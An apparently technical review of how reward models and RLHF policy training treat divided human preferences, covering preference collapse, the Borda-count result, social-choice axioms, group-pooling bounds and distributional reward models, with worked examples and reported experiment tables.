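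That conclusion goes too far because the students never repeated a task in the same format. People contradict themselves even when the format stays the same, so some of the 40% mismatch between formats could come from this ordinary inconsistency. Two students per pair also give only a very rough measure of how contentious each pair is, so the correlation would be low even if exactly the same pairs were difficult in both formats.

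Preferences may also depend on whether people read or hear the responses. Broukhim and colleagues had about nine people rate each response as text and about nine others rate the same words as audio. On average, the two groups rated the same response higher for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Many of the paired responses had similar ratings, and the groups agreed more often when the difference was larger. Longer responses got higher ratings in both media, but the effect was stronger in text.

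Collecting labels in two formats doesn't necessarily resolve disagreements. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined the ratings and direct comparisons, giving four labels per pair, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for the comparisons alone. On the most disputed pairs, alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which still means no agreement. They had picked those pairs because the first two labels were far apart, so extra labels in either format would probably have raised alpha.

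## What a reward model learns from divided labels

Annotators will disagree about some pairs of responses however carefully a developer words the question. Suppose 70% of a large pool of annotators prefer response A to response B, and 30% prefer B. The mathematics of training determines how the preferences of the 30% affect the reward model.

### One divided pair

If the developer keeps every label, 70% of the rows for this pair name A as the winner and 30% name B. Write d for the score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The average Bradley-Terry penalty per row is

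L(d) = −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d)

The slope of L is σ(d) − 0.7, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7. That gives

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

At this gap, the average penalty is 0.61. It rises to 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, and to 0.95 if the gap is 3, because the model then assigns a very low probability to the 30% of labels in the minority. Keeping those labels in the training data therefore limits how large the gap becomes.

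Majority labels weaken that effect. Random panels of three choose A 78% of the time, so the best gap becomes ln(0.784 / 0.216), or 1.29. Panels of five choose A 84% of the time, for a gap of 1.64, and panels of 25 choose it 98% of the time, for a gap of 4.0. As panels get larger, the labels approach unanimity and the gap grows without limit, even if the majority is only 51%.

These percentages assume that many panels judge the pair. In practice, one panel votes once, and the penalty for that single row keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stays finite mainly because the model also trains on similar pairs with the opposite label and because training stops.

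### What policy training does to the gap

The next stage trains the assistant to maximize its average score, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Most papers on this question call the strength of that penalty β rather than τ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. For each response y, setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

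r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β). In the ratio of two responses the constants cancel, which leaves

π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp(d / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and d is ln(7/3), the odds of A over B become (7/3)^(1/β). These odds are 7 to 3 at β = 1 and about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1.

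| Labels used | Labels for A | Best score gap | Odds of A at β = 1 | Odds of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Majority of 3 | 78% | 1.29 | 3.6 to 1 | 400,000 to 1 |
| Majority of 5 | 84% | 1.64 | 5.1 to 1 | 13 million to 1 |
| Majority of 9 | 90% | 2.21 | 9.1 to 1 | 4 billion to 1 |

At β = 0.1, keeping every label means that response B comes up here once in 4,800 answers instead of once in 400,000, a difference hardly any user would notice. A developer who wants the assistant to keep giving B some of the time has to change the policy stage too.

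The table assumes that the reward model reaches the best gap for this pair, that policy training reaches its optimum, and that the starting odds are even. Stopping policy training early leaves the assistant closer to where it began. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With three or more alternatives, the learned scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which has its own problems.

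### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. Their theory concentrates on β = 1, where a 70/30 split survives training if the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, which they point out is almost never the case. An answer that the starting model rarely writes can stay rare even if most people prefer it. For example, if 70% of people prefer A but the starting model writes B 99 times as often, the odds of A after training are 1/99 × 7/3, so the assistant gives A only about 2% of the time.

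To measure how uneven the starting odds are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller model. The starting model usually gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that the imbalance comes from response length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), so any particular long text is far less probable than a short one. If length is the cause, the result is weaker evidence about lost opinions than it first appears, because there are many more possible long answers than short ones, and an assistant can express a view often even if each exact wording is rare.

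Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider instead the values of β that developers typically use, between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of people prefer one response, and at β = 0.1 the assistant gives it 99.9999% of the time. They add that the same sharpening affects choices nobody cares about, such as which of two synonyms to use. The formula above turns a 55/45 split between synonyms into 88/12 at β = 0.1 and near certainty at β = 0.01.

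Researchers disagree about what causes preference collapse. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents it as what happens without any KL penalty, when the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. Xiao and colleagues prove that result but call it almost trivial. They use the term for the effect of a lopsided starting model when the penalty is in place. Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the penalty as merely opposing it.

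For the divided pair, the formula mostly supports that last account. Raising β strengthens the penalty and always brings the odds closer to those of the starting model, so it reduces sharpening. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the distribution that training aims for, and that this distribution is itself concentrated when the penalty is weak. An assistant may therefore lose variety even when training works as specified.

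Slocum and colleagues still have a good point about the penalty, which is that one number controls two things. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy term, which keeps the assistant close to the starting model, minus an entropy term, which rewards variety. A developer who raises β to protect variety also ties the assistant more tightly to the starting model's habits. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight α and leaves β for the cross-entropy, so that the odds become

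(starting odds)^(β/α) × (7/3)^(1/α)

For the starting model that writes B 99 times as often as A, the three settings give very different assistants:

| Training objective | How often the assistant gives A rather than B |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 2% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% |
| Separate weights, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 60% |

When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, full proportionality (α = 1) lowered quality. The model did best at settings between that and the standard method. The researchers suggest noise as one explanation, since raters of those data disagree 37% of the time. If the 30% who chose B did so by mistake, giving extra weight to the majority removes errors, so sharpening is a fault only to the extent that the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

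Xiao and colleagues went further and removed the starting model from the objective, leaving only the score and an entropy bonus. In theory, the assistant then reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly, but OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard method. They then applied the entropy bonus only to responses that were sufficiently probable under the starting model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

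This version brought the assistant closer to the reward model's preferences. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%). These are the best results across the values of β tested. For Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the improvement was only 13%. The repaired models also wrote much longer responses than the standard ones and usually had lower entropy, which is odd for a method meant to preserve variety. The measure compares the assistant with a reward model, so it cannot show whether the assistant matches the people who supplied the labels.

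Matching the split isn't always desirable either. If 70% of users prefer A and each user gets A or B at random in a 70/30 ratio, 58% receive the response they prefer (0.7² + 0.3²). If everyone gets A, 70% do. Xiao and colleagues are more persuasive about cases where the proportions themselves are what the user needs to know, such as when a restaurant chain asks whether its customers would rather have a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. An assistant that turns a 60/40 preference into near certainty would mislead the chain about its customers.

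### What the score gap mixes together

A gap of 0.85 fits both the divided pool of annotators described earlier, in which 30% always choose B, and the uniform pool, in which everyone leans slightly towards A. It also fits a careless pool, in which everyone strongly prefers A but 60% of the labels are random clicks. The gap combines how many people prefer A, how strongly they prefer it, and how carefully they answer. Policy training treats these pools alike, even though dropping B would fail almost a third of the people in the divided pool and nobody in the careless one.

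The gap also doesn't reflect how much the choice matters to each side. Suppose that A is a joke mocking a religious figure and B is a refusal. The 70% find the joke mildly funny, which is worth 1 point to each of them, and the 30% find it deeply offensive, which is worth −5 points to each of them. The average effect of A is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 points, yet A gets the higher score because each annotator contributes one choice, however much she minds. Policy training at β = 0.1 would make the joke almost certain.

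Shen and colleagues tested the effect of noise by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of training rows. As that share rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. If everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are flipped, the best gap is again 0.85. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, since noise makes the models less certain without reversing their choices. The lower figure is less reassuring, because a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55%, and guessing scores 50%.

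A small gap can therefore come from careless labeling, and a large one from majority voting, so developers can't tell from the gap how divided people are unless they know how the labels were made.

### Trained reward models on divided pairs

In principle, a reward model trained on every label should at least give divided pairs smaller reward gaps than agreed ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with merged labels and once with each annotator's label as its own training row. They trained Bradley-Terry models on both datasets and, on HelpSteer2, also regression models that predict a response's 1-to-5 helpfulness score. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained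 on parts of HelpSteer2.

In the table below, an agreed winner means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie means that most annotators called the pair a tie. For the Bradley-Terry models and Skywork, those two columns give the average probability that the model assigns to the response it scores higher. For the regression models and Nemotron, they give the difference in scores. The last column measures how well a small gap identifies pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. It is the chance that such a pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

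| Model | Labels | Agreed winner | Agreed tie | Accuracy | Detecting divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiPref** | | | | | |
| Bradley-Terry | Merged | 0.79 | 0.66 | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry | All | 0.67 | 0.58 | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Skywork | Published model | 0.84 | 0.76 | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron | Published model | 7.33 | 3.48 | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| **HelpSteer2** | | | | | |
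| Bradley-Terry | Merged | 0.75 | 0.67 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry | All | 0.72 | 0.63 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression | Merged | 1.57 | 0.86 | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression | All | 0.68 | 0.34 | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Every model did slightly worse than guessing at detecting divided pairs, so its reward gaps were no smaller on pairs that sharply divided annotators than on pairs they agreed about. If Zhang and colleagues counted pairs that annotators agreed were ties among the agreed pairs, this may explain part of the poor result, because ties have small gaps too.

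Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on divided pairs as akin to those on agreed ones. This slightly overstates the similarity for the regression model trained on merged labels. Its average gap was 1.57 points for agreed winners, 0.86 for agreed ties and 1.22 for divided pairs, halfway between the two. But when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, the average gap rose to 1.34, whereas a model that had learned where people divide should have shown a smaller gap.

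Keeping every label made the models less confident about all pairs, including those on which nobody dissented. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's confidence in agreed winners fell from 0.79 to 0.67, so the reward gap shrank from about 1.3 to 0.7. The gap on agreed ties also fell by about half. Random label flips have a similar effect, and halving the gaps affects the assistant much as doubling β would.

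The experiment is consistent with the calculation for a single pair, which assumes that the model can distinguish a divided pair from an agreed one. These models had to judge new pairs from the text alone. If a long answer beats a short one unanimously on some prompts and narrowly on others, a model that can't distinguish those prompts will learn an average gap for both. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of scores detected divided pairs better than chance, so the text does contain some clues.

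### Language models as judges of divided pairs

Developers often evaluate a finished assistant by having another language model compare its responses with those of a rival. Zhang and colleagues ran the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks on which Huang and colleagues measured RGPO's gains, on the same kinds of pairs. They recorded how often the judge declared a winner instead of a tie:

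| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive on the most divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties. That is debatable, because a 70/30 pair has a majority winner, and a judge meant to predict the majority should name it. The problem is that a benchmark that only counts wins scores a 70/30 win the same as a unanimous one.

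The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response. On divided MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that flatly stated an inability to comply won 22%. The human votes on the same pairs would make these figures easier to interpret, since a judge that favors compliance may just be matching the majority.

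The pattern was similar for ambiguous prompts. On underspecified requests from CocoNot, a dataset of prompts that an assistant arguably shouldn't just answer, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked what the user meant. Both are reasonable policies, but an assistant that asks for clarification will score lower on a benchmark that uses this kind of judge.

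Zhang and colleagues then looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. They used one of their reward models to rank its prompts by how divisive the responses were likely to be, and read the top 50. On 21 of these prompts, some assistants complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. An assistant asked for clarification on six of those, and its response lost on five. These are few cases, but they show how a benchmark can penalize a cautious policy that some of the people affected would prefer.

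They recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. The benchmarks would then no longer penalize assistants for refusing or asking for clarification, but they would also no longer measure how assistants handle the requests people disagree about most.

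## What no single reward function can represent

The divided pair in the previous section had only two responses, so the one with more votes also got the higher score. With three or more responses, annotators can prefer one to each of the others by a clear majority, and the reward model can still rank a different one first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this with hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes the annotator's identity, the criterion they used, the day of the week and random slips. In their hypothetical case, a company collects feedback on a chatbot that advises high school students about college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.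 The reward model's input includes the answers but not the users' incomes, so it learns to score answers lower for mentioning the grant. This saves most users a little reading but deprives low-income students of information they rely on.

### The Borda theorem

The Borda count of a response is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

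The proof extends the calculation for a single pair, where the slope of the penalty was σ(d) minus the share of labels for A. Each response now appears in several pairs, and at the best fit its slopes add up to zero. For every response a, this means

sum over rivals c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over rivals c of p(a, c)

where p(a, c) is the share of annotators who prefer a to c. The model's predicted wins for each response therefore add up to its actual wins. Now suppose that B wins more than A in the data, but its score is no higher than A's. The model would then give A at least as good a chance as B against every rival, so A's predicted total would be at least as high as B's. But the predicted totals equal the actual ones, and B's is higher. B must therefore have the higher score.

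The Borda order is often harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response independently, as carelessness might, the Borda order matches the order of average utility, or how much people value each response on average. Lasting disagreement usually violates this condition, because people agree about some responses and disagree about others.

The hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of label, with nothing to mark which was which, did so for 25.1%. The effect is probably smaller in the original data, where the prompts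 tend to indicate which criterion applies. The researchers removed that clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion.

### A majority winner that comes second

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other two by 60 to 40, so its Borda count, the sum of its vote shares against them, is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B loses to A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its count is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The reward model therefore puts B first, with best-fitting scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

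| Comparison | Annotators | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three percentages wrong because no three scores can reproduce them. If A beats both B and C 60% of the time, B and C must have the same score, but then the model would predict a tie between them.

If the developer removes C, A gets the higher score, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. Policy training then magnifies the difference in scores. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B and β = 0.1, training with C in the data makes it about 21 times as likely to give B as A. Without C, it becomes about 58 times as likely to give A as B.

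Merging labels can also change the winner. The theorem applies to consensus labels too, with shares of panels in place of shares of annotators. In this example, A comes first if it wins more than two thirds of the labels against each rival. Panels of three choose A 65% of the time, so B still leads, but panels of five choose A 68% of the time, which puts A first.

B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. But B's lead depends on C, a response the assistant may never give, and that is harder to defend.

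The lead also depends on how often C appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to data in which some responses are more common than others, so that frequent opponents count for more. In the example above, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. In a case from the paper, annotators split almost evenly between two responses, and raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses their order.

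A model that often writes near-copies of C can therefore change the ranking by accident. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make it robust to such clones. But even if all the copies of C counted as one response, B would still come first.

### How much people care

In the earlier example of the joke about a religious figure, the response that got most of the labels left people worse off on average. Comparisons alone don't reveal when this happens. If 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B and the other 30% lose 10 each, the average effect of A is −2.3. If the 30% lose 0.1 each, it is +0.67. A gets 70% of the labels in both cases, as long as people always choose what they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no method, with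 or without the Bradley-Terry model, can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses. This usually gives very strong feelings less weight than an average of utilities would. That is bad for the low-income students, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

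Labels contain some information about how strongly people feel if people make fewer mistakes when they care more. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit from A, 30% lose 10, and each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A gets 51% of the labels. If the 30% lost only 0.1, A would get 65%. But A would also get 51% if they lost 100, or if everyone very slightly preferred A.

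The average utility gap of −2.3 would correspond to 9% of labels favoring A, not 51%. Shirali and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to this mismatch, because DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of a person with the average utility gap.

### Incentives to misreport

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose 55% rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, A, C. With honest labels, A's count is 0.55 + 1 = 1.55 and B's is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, so A comes first. B's supporters can't raise B's count any further, but they can lower A's by claiming to prefer C to A. If slightly more than 10% of all annotators do this, A's count falls below 1.45 and B wins. If everyone on both sides lies this way, C comes second even though everyone likes it least.

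Siththaranjan and colleagues point out the incentive but don't test whether annotators act on it. Paid annotators have little reason to, since they rarely know which other responses are in the data, and a developer may remove them for disagreeing too often. Users of a product, or an organized campaign among them, have more to gain. Changing the voting rule wouldn't fully solve the problem. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic rule that can select at least three different winners is open to manipulation, unless one person always decides the winner.

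### Overruling a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward learning by axioms from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. One axiom, Pareto optimality, requires the combined ranking to place one response above another if everyone prefers it. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires the method to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists.

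The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the 60/40 example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the reward model puts B first.

Ge and colleagues show that reward learning can violate even Pareto optimality when the reward is linear (a weighted sum of fixed features of the response). Their theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, and holds even if every annotator ranks every response.

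The two features in their construction could be length and warmth. The majority like warmth a lot and length a little, while the minority dislike length and don't care about warmth. Everyone prefers the slightly shorter and slightly warmer of two nearly identical responses, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is shorter. The other responses in the data differ much more in length, and the majority prefer the longer ones. Length alone fits those comparisons best, so the model gives length a positive weight and warmth almost none. It then scores the longer of the two similar responses higher, though nobody prefers it.

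It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Liu and colleagues describe reward models as a linear layer on top of a language model's features, of which a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096. Ge and colleagues hold the features fixed, but developers usually train them together with that layer. The failure would disappear if the model could give every response any score.

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on consensus labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency if the loss penalizes it only for contradicting majorities. However, every linear method that uses only which response each majority prefers fails Pareto optimality. Such a method can't distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one, so when it can't satisfy every majority, it may overrule the unanimous one.

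They also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. Each response gets a point for every other response it beats by majority vote. The rule then fills the ranking from the top down. At each position, it places the highest-scoring remaining response that a linear reward can rank there without overruling a unanimous preference. This result is theoretical, and they don't claim that the rule trains better assistants. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

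### Pooling a majority with a minority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents an impossibility result for populations made up of groups. A reward model trained on pooled labels learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Suppose 80% of the population choose A 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 10% of the time. The pooled labels favor A 74% of the time, 16 points from the majority's preference and 64 from the minority's.

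For linear rewards, they prove that the parameters of the pooled reward differ from those of group u's own reward by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the population, and D is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. With more than two, ε is how much further group u is from some reference group than any other group is, and the theorem requires it to be positive.

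Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much worse the pooled assistant does on the group's own objective than an assistant trained only for that group. The bound is ε(1 − η)/D² times a constant that depends on the features, the policy and the KL penalty. The proof sketch squares the difference in rewards, so ε(1 − η) should probably be squared too. That would lower the bound, but the bound would still grow as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

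They also tested the effect with annotators simulated by GPT-4. They varied the ratio of two groups in the training data and measured the reward model's accuracy on each group. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
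| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin flip, but its weighted accuracy is about the same as when the groups are the same size. A developer who checked only overall accuracy on a representative sample would miss the problem.

### How much average utility can be lost

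In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training at least satisfies people on average. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half of the achievable average utility.

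They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that each person's choices follow an individual Bradley-Terry model. The parameter s (β in their paper) sets how sharply choices depend on utility. If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

Without a KL constraint, the distortion of standard RLHF is at most the square of this number.

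| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from populations in which every comparison splits about evenly. With s = 5, suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group chooses A over any other response 99.3% of the time and the second does so 38% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. A's average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but nobody could tell from the labels that A is better on average.

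The KL constraint can make RLHF much worse. Suppose annotators mostly compare A and B with a third response, C, that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C. But the constraint keeps the assistant close to the starting model, so it has to choose between A and B, the comparison that the scores fit worst. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with s. Nash Learning from Human Feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. Its distortion never exceeds the lower limit in the table.

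These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility real assistants lose. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared responses come from the starting model.

### What more annotators would fix

Adding annotators reduces sampling error, so the developer learns more precisely how people in general split on each pair. But most of the limits above would remain even if the developer knew every split exactly.

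| Limit | Would more annotators fix it? | What could |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about how people split on a pair | Yes | |
| The majority's choice can lose | Only through larger panels and consensus labels | A different voting rule |
| The ranking depends on the other responses | No | A different choice of responses or voting rule |
| Labels don't show how much people care | No | Ratings, or many judgments per person |
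| The model can overrule a unanimous preference | No | More flexible features or a different rule |
| Pooling moves the reward away from the minority | Not in the same proportions | Separate assistants for each group |

Recruiting more people from the minority would bring the pooled reward closer to their preferences, but further from the majority's.

If each person judged the same pairs many times, a developer could estimate how strongly they care from how consistently they choose. Gölz and colleagues note that this would in principle reduce distortion to 1, the ideal value. But it works only if consistency reflects strength of feeling, and someone can be perfectly consistent about a trivial preference. Ratings are a more direct measure, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting them by least squares recovers average utility if everyone's ratings measure utility on the same scale.

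Shirali and colleagues study how DPO could use information about who gave each label. A developer who has two labels from the same person can make an approximate correction. If every type of user judges every pair, a corrected loss can find the policy that is best on average, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. This can work because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B depend on the sum of their utility gaps. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can also use the pairs on which types disagree and still find the best policy. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each type, but this takes more resources.

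### Which compromise to make

One reply to these results is that any single assistant must compromise, however well it has learned people's preferences. If it can't tell who is asking, it can't give A to the people who want A and B to the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that separate reward models don't remove this problem if one assistant has to serve everyone. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

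RLHF's default compromise is the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer could first learn, for each pair of responses, what share of people prefer one to the other, and choose a voting rule afterwards. Majority rule would pick A in the 60/40 example, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

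Chakraborty and colleagues would instead maximize the utility of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't identify that group. Suppose one group scores A at 3 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest score is 0 under A and 1 under B, so B is better for the worst-off group. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but the lowest score is now 3 under A and 1 under B, so A is better. A has the higher average either way, which is why Shirali and colleagues prefer to use the average. But averaging still requires information about how strongly people feel, which anonymous comparisons lack.

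Some of the losses are avoidable. In another of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, 80% of simulated users wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, and an assistant trained to serve the worse-off group learned to write them.

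## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A reward model can represent disagreement instead of giving each response one score for everybody. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores, which can be wide for responses that divide people. An annotator-specific model predicts a particular person's choices from their identity, traits or earlier judgments. This lets an assistant answer different people differently, which a spread of scores can't do, but it requires more information about who gave each label.

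### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning together with their theorem about the Borda count. It needs only ordinary anonymous comparisons. In one version, the reward model gives each response an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats a person's score as a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. When an annotator prefers A to B, the penalty is

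−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Another version predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that people either love or hate.

Comparisons contain little information about the spread. If 70% of labels favor A, the fraction inside Φ should be about 0.52, but the averages could be 0.52 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 5.2 apart with a combined standard deviation of 10. Comparisons with other responses can narrow this down, but many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the model has to generalize from similar prompts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding coarse labels of response quality to determine the spread.

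To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of variance that the responses themselves explain:

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

An r² of 1 would mean that the text alone determines the scores. On Anthropic's data, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together, so the measure picked up the mixture of two criteria. The version with evenly spaced scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. By these figures, hidden context accounts for 11% or 37% of the variance in the helpfulness data, depending on the version. The measure is therefore better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much disagreement a single dataset contains.

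The researchers also tested whether the spread could help a reward model resist jailbreaks. All the models below trained on the combined data.

| Reward model | How it ranks answers | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation | Average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and standard deviation | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
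| Evenly spaced scores | Average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the spread made the models slightly more vulnerable when they ranked responses by average score. The improvement came from ranking by the 1st percentile, the score that a response should exceed 99% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A joke about a religious figure with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 would get −2.0. A refusal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would get −0.5, so it would rank higher.

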